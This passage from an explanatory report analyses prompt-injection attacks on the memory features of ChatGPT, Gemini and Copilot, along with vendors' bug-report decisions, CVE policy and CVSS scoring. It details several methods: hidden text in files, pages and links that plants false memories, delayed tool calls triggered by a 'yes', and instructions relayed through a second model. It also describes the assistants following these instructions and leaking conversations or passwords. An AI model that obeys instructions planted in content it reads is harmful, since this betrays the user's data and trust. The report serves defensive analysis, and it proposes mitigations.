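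Suppose the stranger's newsletter contains an instruction for Dana's assistant to remember that she always books travel through a certain agency. The assistant saves this as a memory while summarizing her mail, and Dana then deletes the newsletter. Two months later she asks for help with a trip, and the assistant recommends the agency as her usual choice. By then a filter has no hostile email to catch, and the memory may look just like one Dana asked for.

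Memory also gives an attacker more chances to steal data. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) points out that without memory, an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt. Suppose a user mentions a password in one conversation out of 50. An attack confined to one conversation has a 2 percent chance of catching a password. If a planted instruction works in each of the user's next 100 conversations, the chance that at least one contains a password is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

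### OpenAI's "model safety issue"

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free users and most paid plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, Johann Rehberger reported that text written by a stranger could change ChatGPT's memory.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes three tests. A Google Doc that the user brought into a chat could plant false memories, and so could an uploaded image. Web pages worked less well, because ChatGPT read the page but at first wouldn't save anything. Rehberger found no block by OpenAI on using the memory tool after browsing, and when a page contained instructions to create a picture and save a memory, ChatGPT did both at least two or three times. Rehberger could also plant dozens of memories at once or delete all the stored ones.

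OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. In the post, Rehberger asked for the reasoning and argued that the attack clearly damaged the integrity of the user's stored memories and all later conversations. The label fits part of the attack, since the model shouldn't have obeyed the document. But the attack also changed data in the user's account, which OpenAI's software could have blocked. OpenAI seems to have been working on the problem already, since the attack was harder to carry out through web pages than through documents or images.

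In June Rehberger sent a second report, in which the planted memory was an instruction to steal the user's conversations. ChatGPT's new Mac app had shipped without the url_safe check on image addresses. After the app read a malicious web page, ChatGPT saved a memory that made it add an invisible image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. Rehberger's server then received what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, in both the current conversation and new ones. OpenAI released a fixed version of the app in September.

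That fix blocked the data theft but left the memory tool unchanged. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* says that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories. CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw* quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "an area of ongoing research". That is true, but it doesn't explain why a stranger's document could still trigger the memory tool without the user's approval.

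### Tenable's findings

Tenable then found a way around one of OpenAI's structural defenses. ChatGPT passes web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which can't see the user's memories. But ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answer as part of the conversation. Tenable put instructions in a blog comment that made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions, which ChatGPT followed by updating its memory. The new memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every response, using the bing.com links that url_safe trusted.

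Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on December 30, 2024, after several replies directed it to Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it couldn't use. Tenable then asked for an update six times between January 12 and March 16, 2025. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* rates the flaw Medium and says OpenAI had not deployed a fix.

In April 2025 Tenable reported a simpler way to plant a memory. A link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page loaded, and one of Tenable's examples saved an instruction to memory. OpenAI had rolled out a fix to everyone by April 30, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem remained. On July 11, 87 days after the report, OpenAI said that it had improved its link check and added protection against automatically submitted prompts. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*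 (2025) mentions no change to the memory tool. A narrow fix made more sense here than in the earlier cases, because the prompt arrived as if the user had typed it, and a user who types such a request wants ChatGPT to save it.

OpenAI had fixed some of Tenable's findings by November 2025, but neither Tenable nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* says whether memory planting was among them. Tenable demonstrated that attack only on the older GPT-4o model, though it confirmed that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5.

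The problem continued after 2024. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file that planted a memory in ChatGPT, which then carried out the attacker's task before answering any question. OpenAI's exact-address rule should now limit what such a memory can send out, but it doesn't stop a false memory from sending Dana to the wrong travel agency.

### Gemini and the delayed "yes"

Google already had a partial defense when Rehberger tested Gemini's memory, which only paying subscribers could use at the time. Gemini generally wouldn't use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this restriction by delaying the tool call.

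In the demonstration, published in February 2025, the user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add an instruction to the summary to save certain facts if the user replied with a word such as "yes" or "no". The summary ended by asking whether the user wanted to learn more about Albert Einstein. When the user answered, Gemini treated the reply as permission and saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

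Rehberger reported the Gemini memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the delayed tool invocation technique it uses. Google assessed the problem as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. According to the ticket, the product team might still fix it.

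The assessment of low likelihood has some support, since the user had to upload a hostile file and keep chatting, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. But the chatting required was only an answer such as "yes" or "no", which is ordinary user behavior. The assessment of low impact fits the facts Rehberger planted better than those a real attacker would choose. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the harm to an individual user could still be significant.

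Google already knew about the delay technique because Rehberger had used it in an earlier attack that stole data. Techzine reports that Google responded by restricting the links Gemini could display, then did nothing more about the technique because there was no longer a known way to get data out. The technique was therefore still available when Google added memory to Gemini.

The study by Nassi and colleagues also listed permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of threat (abstract on Schneier on Security, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, 2025). But Google responded to all 14 of their attacks together, so its response doesn't show how it would have rated a planted memory alone.

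### Microsoft fixed the planting first

Microsoft added a memory feature to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default. Rehberger found that a document could add false memories or delete real ones. One planted memory made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin. Another contained an instruction to load a font from Rehberger's server whenever the user mentioned a password or code, and to include that password or code in the font's URL.

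OpenAI had closed the route for stealing data but had not fixed the planting of memories, whereas Microsoft fixed the planting first. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025, while the font leak stayed open until March 2026. Microsoft also reported a fix for similar memory flaws in the consumer version of Copilot on December 6, 2025. These flaws involved no data theft, so the AI bug bar doesn't clearly cover them, but Microsoft fixed them in about two months.

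Rehberger thinks the fix was more model training and more filtering of incoming content. That would make it a probabilistic defense, and the next case gives some support to this reading.

### CoSnitch

In December 2025 the security company Varonis reported three more flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. The first let a link submit a prompt without the user pressing Enter, much like Varonis's earlier attacks Reprompt and SearchLeak. The second let that prompt search the user's connected accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive. The prompt could then send the results out by having Copilot fetch a web address that contained them. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email with a password in it.

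The third flaw involved Copilot's memory and didn't need the link. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's memory while the user received a normal summary. Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A company's security staff might act on that answer, so the attack could cause harm without any data leaving the company.

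Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) warns that a memory planted in Copilot survives a password change and the re-enrollment of a device, so staff who follow standard steps after a break-in can leave it in place. Varonis also calls the memory permanent, which is an exaggeration because the user can delete it in the settings.

Microsoft patched the flaws on August 18, 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported them. TechRadar reported that Microsoft had not explained how. Varonis's findings overlap with Rehberger's, and Microsoft had said in early December that it had fixed memory planting in the same product. Rehberger had used uploaded files and Varonis used web pages, so the December fix may have covered only files. Varonis may also have tested before the fix. It gives no exact date for its report, and its tests don't show which explanation is right.

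### Does the CVE cover the memory flaw?

Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to the case. The entry, titled "Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", lists information disclosure as the only impact and doesn't mention memory. Judging by this wording, the CVE covers the data theft but not the planted memory.

The severity score, however, suggests that Microsoft did count the planted memory as part of the vulnerability. Microsoft set the CVSS rating for integrity, which covers unauthorized changes to data, to High. Planting a memory would explain that rating, since stealing an email doesn't change any data. But Microsoft set integrity to None in the CVE entry for Rehberger's Microsoft 365 Copilot findings, so that entry appears to leave out the memory flaws.

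The High rating is still weak evidence. Microsoft also set availability to High for CVE-2026-24301, although Varonis didn't describe making Copilot unavailable, so the ratings may not match the individual flaws closely. Microsoft credited two finders besides Varonis's researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee, and they may have reported something Varonis did not. According to the entry, Microsoft has fully mitigated the vulnerability, but the entry doesn't show whether a web page can still write to Copilot's memory.

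### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies, as well as researchers, have tried to write to assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers studied links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant a recommendation. The companies put the prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". A visitor who clicked one got a summary, but the prompt also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

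All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do the most harm. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories but didn't measure how often they succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in Copilot. The study is good evidence that companies want to plant memories, but much weaker evidence that their attempts work.

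Microsoft's article calls an assistant with a planted recommendation "compromised", a term security staff normally use for a system that an attacker has broken into. Nobody in these cases stole anything or took over an account. MSRC's bug bar gives no severity to an attack that only influences an assistant's answers, so MSRC might tell a researcher who reported one of these buttons that it isn't a vulnerability. The article came from the Defender security research group, which doesn't triage reports.

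### Lasting compromise or deletable note?

A vendor can make a decent case that a planted memory is a minor problem, equivalent to a wrong answer that persists. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot display "Memory updated" when they save something, and users can read their memories, delete them or turn the feature off. The feature is also designed to save details without being asked. Models sometimes save the wrong things even without an attacker, as Rehberger noticed when ChatGPT sometimes called tools for no apparent reason.

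The visibility argument is strongest when a memory is saved and weakens afterward. Dana might notice a line of small print while reading about her mail, but two months later she has little reason to wonder why her assistant favors one travel agency. Microsoft lists user control over memories among its protections, but warns in the same article that users who suspected manipulation wouldn't know how to check or fix it. Her employer may also struggle to check, because changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the employer's audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, quoted by Rehberger.

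Whether a planted memory should count as a vulnerability depends largely on whether the vendor could prevent the attack without ruining the feature. Vendors often can't prevent misleading summaries, because the assistant has to read an email to summarize it. Saving a memory is a separate step in which the model calls a tool and conventional software carries out the call, so the vendor can enforce a rule there regardless of what the model writes. "Intended behavior" is therefore a weaker defense for planted memories than for altered summaries. The user's ability to delete a planted memory doesn't make it a feature either, just as few people would accept a web page editing a visitor's address book because the visitor could undo the change.

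### What would count as a fix

Only two of the changes below could reliably keep the false note about Dana's travel agency out of her assistant's memory.

| Change | Effect on the false note | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block addresses that could carry data | None | Stops theft only |
| Train the model and filter incoming text | Makes it less likely | Attackers can try new wording |
| Ask Dana before saving | Stops it if she reads the request and refuses | More interruptions |
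| Disable saving once outside text is in the chat | Stops it | An assistant that reads mail could rarely save anything |
| Record where each memory came from | Makes it easier to find and delete | Someone has to look |

Before saving a memory, the software has to display a confirmation box that shows the exact text to be saved. A question in the chat isn't enough, because the user may be agreeing to something else. In the Gemini attack, the user said "yes" to an offer of more facts about Einstein, not to saving a memory.

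Asking users to approve every memory would be tiresome. Rehberger suggests that an assistant save a memory automatically when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise only propose it. Dana could then tell her assistant to remember her seat preference without having to confirm it, while anything prompted by the newsletter would need her approval. This wouldn't stop a link that submits a prompt in her name, so the vendor would also have to prevent links from doing that. Rehberger also recommends that an assistant always ask before deleting all its memories, and that vendors limit how many it can add at once.

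Disabling the tool is stricter, but it has to stay disabled for the rest of the conversation, because a delayed instruction would get past a block that ends with the summary. The block would also have to cover text that reaches the main model through a second model, as in Tenable's attack.

A record of each memory's source would help after an attack succeeds. If Dana learned that the newsletter was hostile, she could delete everything her assistant had saved while reading it and keep the rest. Her employer could search for the same source in other employees' memories if the vendor also recorded memory changes in an audit log.

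## When does a flaw in a hosted assistant get a CVE, and how is it scored?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are hosted assistants, meaning their vendors run most of the software on their own servers. The CVE catalogue long left out most flaws in hosted services. Since 2024 its rules have encouraged vendors to list serious ones even if customers have nothing to install, but vendors still have a lot of discretion. Microsoft has published CVEs for several Copilot leaks, while OpenAI generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. A CVE's severity score comes from a fixed formula, but analysts can disagree about the inputs.

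### Who assigns the numbers

The CVE program authorizes software vendors, security researchers, bug bounty companies and others to assign CVE numbers. Each of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign numbers only within an agreed scope, which for a vendor is usually its own products.

The vendor normally decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number. But under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), that decision can pass to a supervising organization, called a Root, if the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours. The Root must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has another CNA assign the number.

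The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not count behavior that has no security impact. They also should not count a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor made a specific mistake in building it.

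EchoLeak shows how that rule could apply to prompt injection. Getting past Microsoft's classifier probably wouldn't get a CVE by itself, because such classifiers always miss some attacks. The gap in Microsoft's link filter was a specific mistake, so it could qualify for one.

The number of CVEs is a poor measure of the number of flaws. Under the rules, CNAs should assign separate CVEs to flaws that a vendor can fix independently, but they have to judge where one flaw ends and another begins. Microsoft assigned one CVE to SearchLeak, an attack that combined three flaws, and one to each of the three ReLeak attacks.

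### Why the catalogue left out hosted services

For years the CVE Program concentrated on software that customers had to update themselves, because security staff use CVEs to find which of their machines need updates, and they can't update a vendor's servers. One test in the program's *CVE Counting Rules* was whether customers could install or control the affected software or the flaw was only in an online service.

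In 2019 the CVE program allowed CVEs for cloud flaws that customers or other companies had to help resolve. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that, at the time, Microsoft assigned a CVE to a cloud flaw only when it had to tell customers to do something specific. EchoLeak would not have met that test, because Microsoft fixed it without help from customers.

The CVE Program replaced this approach in version 4.0 of its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which its board approved on May 8, 2024, and which took effect on August 8. We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast featuring three board members, describes the new approach as technology neutral. The current version prohibits CNAs from basing decisions solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or artificial intelligence. It recommends a CVE if either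 the flaw could cause significant harm or anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

These are recommendations. A vendor that is a CNA judges for itself whether a flaw in its product could cause significant harm. If it can't reach a clear decision, it should assign a CVE number.

When every product in an entry exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Security staff can use the tag to separate these entries from those that require an update. The CNA must not use the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves.

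*Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) announced Microsoft's first "Cloud Service CVEs" under the new approach. Microsoft publishes these even when customers don't need to do anything. In its SearchLeak entry, for example, Microsoft wrote that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the CVE for transparency.

Google Cloud made a similar promise for critical flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. For example, a 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, CVE-2026-14934, describes a critical flaw that could have let a signed-in attacker take over another customer's code repository. Google had already fixed it, and customers didn't need to act. The promise covers only critical flaws in Google Cloud's products, so it doesn't guarantee a CVE for a cloud flaw that Google rates below critical or for any flaw in the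 consumer Gemini app.

### Does any ChatGPT flaw have a CVE?

At least one flaw in ChatGPT has a CVE number, but OpenAI didn't assign it. MITRE, which helps run the CVE program and assigns numbers when no other CNA will, published the entry in May 2025. The flaw was that ChatGPT displayed SVG files, which are images written as code, as pictures instead of showing the code as text. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), this let an attacker insert web page code that most browsers would process.

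That July, Google assigned a CVE to a flaw in Operator, an OpenAI agent that browsed the web for its user. A malicious site could fill the screen with a fake browser window and collect whatever the user typed, such as a password. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-7021* (2025) lists the affected version only as "SaaS", meaning software that the vendor hosts. Both entries describe web flaws that didn't depend on hidden text steering the model.

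OpenAI is now a CNA and can assign CVE numbers itself. In the policy it published on November 20, 2025, OpenAI limits them to exploitable and important security flaws and generally excludes flaws on its own servers. It also excludes model safety problems, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The policy doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, so a flaw that lets an attacker steal email this way might count as a security flaw, but the server exclusion would still keep most ChatGPT leaks out of the CVE catalogue.

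Under the current policy, the 2024 leak in ChatGPT's Mac app would probably get a CVE, because OpenAI distributes the app and users had to update it. The same theft through the website probably wouldn't get one, even though it would expose the same conversation.

OpenAI's policy is hard to reconcile with the CVE program's rules. The program recommends a CVE for a flaw that could cause significant harm, such as exposing a connected mailbox, even if customers don't need to take any action. OpenAI has some leeway because it wrote "generally" and the program only recommends assignment. But if OpenAI refuses a CVE only because a flaw is "server-side", it appears to be deciding based on the type of technology alone, which the rules prohibit.

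A researcher who has published such a flaw can also go to a Root, which must assess the flaw if the vendor has said in advance that it won't assign a CVE number. The rules treat that statement like a refusal. OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out CVE numbers for every hosted flaw, so the researcher may still have to ask OpenAI first.

### Installed coding tools

CVEs are routine for coding tools that run on a developer's computer, because the developer has to install the fix. For example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773 on August 12, 2025, for a flaw in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio that could let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine. The entry links to Embrace The Red's account of how prompt injection could do this.

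The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 as affected, so developers can check their version number to see whether they need to update. The EchoLeak entry has only a dash for the version because Microsoft changes Copilot on its servers and customers don't choose a version.

OpenAI also follows the usual practice for its installed coding tool, Codex. In 2025 it patched CVE-2025-59532, a flaw in the sandbox meant to keep Codex inside the folder where the user had started work. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package* explains that Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the one it was allowed to change. Codex could then write files and run commands elsewhere on the computer, though the separate block on network access still worked.

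Researchers found more Codex flaws for the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest. One, CVE-2026-19591, let an attacker run code if a developer opened a malicious folder, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The organizers reported it to OpenAI on June 2 and published it 100 days later, on September 10, when an update was available. OpenAI is therefore used to working with CVEs, and their absence from most ChatGPT reports reflects its policy on hosted services.

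### Calculating a CVSS score

A CVSS 3.1 base score depends on the answers to eight questions. Four of them concern how hard the attack is, and each answer has a fixed value.

| Question | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity: must conditions outside the attacker's control be right? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
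| Privileges: what access does the attacker need beforehand? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction: must someone else take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

Multiplying the four values together and then by 8.22 gives the exploitability score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Three more questions ask how badly the attack harms confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). High harm counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0. The formula combines them into one number, *H*:

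*H* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

The eighth question is about scope, which is "changed" if a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's security authority. For example, a program might escape its sandbox and read the rest of the computer. The answer determines which formulas to use.

With unchanged scope:

Impact = 6.42 × *H*

Score = exploitability + impact

With changed scope:

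Impact = 7.52 × (*H* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*H* − 0.02)¹⁵

Score = 1.08 × (exploitability + impact)

The score can't exceed 10, and it is 0 if there is no impact. It rounds up to one decimal place, so 6.43 becomes 6.5. Changed scope also raises the values for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50, but that doesn't affect the Copilot leaks below because the attacker needed no privileges.

Suppose an attacker can steal Dana's mail over the network, and the attack has low complexity and requires no privileges or user interaction. The impact on confidentiality is high, there is no impact on integrity or availability, and the scope is unchanged.

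Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The impact and exploitability scores add up to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If Dana has to click a link, the last 0.85 in the exploitability formula becomes 0.62. This lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the total to 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

If the attack instead needs no click, changes scope and also does low harm to integrity, *H* is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657, and the impact is 4.72. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. Most of the increase comes from the change in scope, which alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

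### Why the same flaw can have two scores

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its own scores alongside the vendor's. The table shows the ratings used to calculate the scores for four flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. All four could be exploited over a network without privileges, and had a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability.

| Flaw and scorer | Complexity | User interaction | Scope | Integrity | Score |
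| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | Low | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, NVD | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Low | Required | Unchanged | None | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, NVD | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| Web page preview leak, Microsoft | High | Required | Unchanged | None | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-26133, Microsoft | Low | Required | Unchanged | Low | 7.1 |

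The calculation matches all six scores. For EchoLeak, GCVE (2025) also lists separate exploitability and impact scores, which are 3.9 and 4.7 from Microsoft and 3.9 and 3.6 from the NVD. These match the worked examples too, so the difference between the NVD's 7.5 and Microsoft's 9.3 comes entirely from their different answers on scope and integrity.

The two SearchLeak scores differ only on whether the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft's score, which says it does, is clearly the better one, since the victim had to click a link. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io, shows that the NVD added its score on June 8, a week before The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) described the click. The NVD's analysts may have relied on Microsoft's one-sentence description, which doesn't mention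 a click, though Microsoft's published score did include user interaction.

It is harder to say who was right about EchoLeak. Microsoft may have considered scope changed because an email made Copilot take data from other places, and it may have counted the manipulated answer as harm to integrity. But SearchLeak also made Copilot search a mailbox and manipulate an answer, yet Microsoft scored it as unchanged scope with no harm to integrity. If Microsoft had scored those two metrics as it did for EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have received an 8.2.

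The user interaction rating for EchoLeak is also debatable. Microsoft and the NVD both rated it "none", although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. If the question counts as interaction, Microsoft's score falls from 9.3 to 8.2 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. Microsoft did rate interaction as required for the web page preview leak, in which the victim opened a malicious Word document before typing to Copilot. It may have distinguished between opening an attacker's file and asking an ordinary work question, which seems reasonable, but the entries give no reason.

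The question of user interaction may also explain why Microsoft raised its score for the code interpreter flaw in ReLeak from 7.4 to 8.6. A network attack with low complexity, changed scope and high harm to confidentiality alone scores 7.4 if it needs user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. Other combinations can also produce 7.4, so this is only a guess.

Microsoft's severity labels add to the confusion because they come from a different process from the scores. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Microsoft labeled the web page preview leak Critical but scored it 5.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows that it labeled another Copilot leak Important, with a higher score of 7.1. The scores differ because Microsoft rated attack complexity "high" for the first leak and integrity impact "low" for the second. Otherwise, both would have scored 6.5.

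Scores from different versions of CVSS aren't directly comparable either. Google and the NVD gave the Operator flaw similar scores but disagreed about how hard the attack was. Google scored it 6.9 under the newer CVSS 4.0, assuming high complexity and an attacker with some privileges. The NVD scored it 6.5 under version 3.1, assuming low complexity and no privileges, according to vuln.today's *Operator CVE-2025-7021* (2025).

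### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. The nearest field, attack complexity, has only two values, low and high. Suppose the stranger's newsletter steals Dana's code on one try in five. The flaw scores 7.5 if an analyst chooses low complexity and 5.9 if the analyst chooses high. Either score stays the same if the success rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. This is usually a small problem for ordinary software flaws, but the success of a prompt injection can depend on its wording and on which model the vendor is running that week.

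Stealing one password and stealing a whole mailbox can also both count as high harm to confidentiality. The formula doesn't include the number of people exposed, although a flaw in a hosted assistant can affect every customer at once. It also doesn't include how long the harm lasts, so a planted memory that lasts for months scores higher than a false answer that disappears with the conversation only if the analyst rates its harm to integrity higher.

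The base score stays the same after the vendor fixes the flaw. CVSS has an optional temporal score that accounts for a fix, but for SearchLeak it lowered the score only from 6.5 to 5.7. Such a small reduction makes sense for installed software, where many users may not have updated yet. For a hosted service, a complete server-side fix protects every customer at once, so the remaining risk should be close to zero.

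EPSS, a separate measure that estimates the chance that someone will see attackers using a flaw within the next 30 days, has a similar problem. On November 16, 2026, it gave EchoLeak a 7.2 percent chance, higher than for about 94 percent of listed flaws, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier. Attackers could still try the old attack email, but it shouldn't work. A company that used EPSS to set priorities would have no fix to install.

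### What customers lose without a public record

There is a fair argument against giving CVEs to hosted flaws that the vendor has already fixed, because entries that require no action may distract security staff. They already have long lists to work through, and Microsoft's June 2026 update alone covered 206 vulnerabilities. The tag for hosted services reduces this problem because staff can use it to filter those entries out.

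But customers may have work to do even if they can't install anything. If Dana's employer learns that strangers could have read its mail through ChatGPT last summer, it can change any passwords in those messages and ask OpenAI whether anyone took data. It may also have to tell its own clients. Without a record from the vendor, the employer depends on the researcher to publish. Radware did so for ShadowLeak, but there were still two dates for the fix, a month apart. If OpenAI finds and fixes a flaw itself, customers may never hear of it.

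The missing records also make vendors hard to compare. A company that searched the catalogue would find far more leaks under Copilot than under ChatGPT, but much of the difference could reflect Microsoft's decision to publish. The counts alone therefore don't show that ChatGPT is safer.

Microsoft's CVE entries typically describe a Copilot leak in only one sentence and omit the dates when customers were exposed. To decide whether to investigate, a customer would need those dates and would need to know whether the vendor had searched its logs for thefts. Entries can also arrive late, as they did for two of the three ReLeak flaws. The CVE program recommends publishing an entry within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made its number public, so Microsoft still had a few days to publish when Cato announced the flaws.

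## Are the vendors' reasons for closing reports sound?

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft close reports for reasons that are common across the AI industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. Of these vendors, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws and 40 percent ran a bug bounty. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws, and some of those explained why they put certain AI flaws out of scope.

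| Reason for exclusion | Vendors |
| --- | --- |
| No demonstrable impact | 8 |
| Expected behavior of the model | 7 |
| Not reproducible | 5 |
| Low risk | 4 |
| No patch possible | 2 |

These are written policies, and a vendor may decide differently when it sees a working attack. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also closed reports as social engineering, model safety issues or already known. Each of these reasons fits some reports, but vendors have also used them to close reports they don't fit.

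### When "intended behavior" is a fair answer

An assistant can't summarize an email without letting the email affect the summary. If a vendor treated every such effect as a flaw, it would have to treat ordinary use as one too. No patch could keep the useful effects and remove the rest. GitHub states in its policy that it accepts some low risks as a "security/usability trade-off".

But a vendor intends its assistant to read the email, not to follow instructions in it. Google's own defenses are meant to catch the kind of email it had labeled intended behavior in 2024. Vendors also change what they consider intended. OpenAI called displaying images a feature in 2023 and later restricted it.

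"Intended behavior" is a good reason for closing a report only if the feature needs the behavior. To summarize an email, the assistant has to read it, but it doesn't have to load an image from a URL the model has just written or add a note to Dana's saved memories. The vendor can restrict both without making the summary worse.

The name a researcher gives a flaw may also affect the outcome of the report. Piao and colleagues found that policies put AI flaws in scope in 29 of 32 mentions when they described them by the security goal violated, such as control over access to data, compared with 10 of 14 mentions of "prompt injection" and 3 of 11 of "jailbreaking". An email that steals Dana's meeting code is both a prompt injection and unauthorized access to data, and it does her the same harm whichever name the report uses.

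### Blaming the trick or the click

Google dismissed FireTail's hidden calendar text as social engineering. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that users are responsible. Google's position is defensible because a scammer who can't hide a false warning can write it openly, and people will still believe it. Email services also deliver false messages, which is not usually considered a vulnerability in email.

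However, Dana can judge an ordinary scam by its sender and wording. When Gemini presents a stranger's text as its own answer, she loses both clues. The stranger deceives her by first manipulating Gemini's output, through a flaw she can't fix.

OpenAI makes the same comparison but draws a different conclusion. In March 2026 it wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, but it meant that attackers were manipulating the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams as a reason to keep strengthening defenses. Whether an attack is social engineering doesn't determine who can best prevent it. In FireTail's case, Google could have deleted the invisible characters. Google's reason would be much better if an email openly asked Dana to call a number and Gemini accurately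 reported that request to her.

Vendors have a stronger case when they give a lower rating to an attack that needs a click. Dana may notice something odd, or her employer's web filter may block the site. This justifies a lower severity rating but not closing the report, because an attacker who wants data from any one employee can write to all of them. If each of 100 employees independently has a 3 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

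The argument gets stronger as the number of unusual steps increases. If an attack needs three such steps and each employee has a 10 percent chance of taking each one, the chance of success per employee is one in 1,000. Among 100 employees, the attacker has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But asking an assistant for a summary is not an unusual step, and Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and CoSnitch, both serious leaks, even though they required a click.

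### Safety issue or security flaw?

OpenAI's former policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, was that model problems don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't standalone flaws that engineers can fix directly. This is true of the model itself. Developers can't delete a line of code to stop it from following a stranger's instructions, and training it against one wording may leave others that work. For example, Håkon Måløy got around Microsoft's first fix for an attack on Copilot in Word within a week. A vendor that paid a bounty for every new wording could keep paying indefinitely.

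These are good reasons to send a report to a different team, but not to close it. Many of the attacks also depend on software outside the model, such as a memory tool or the code that loads images, which engineers can fix directly.

OpenAI has partly accepted this. In the survey, it was one of eight vendors that took AI reports only through a separate channel with no reward, but it has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

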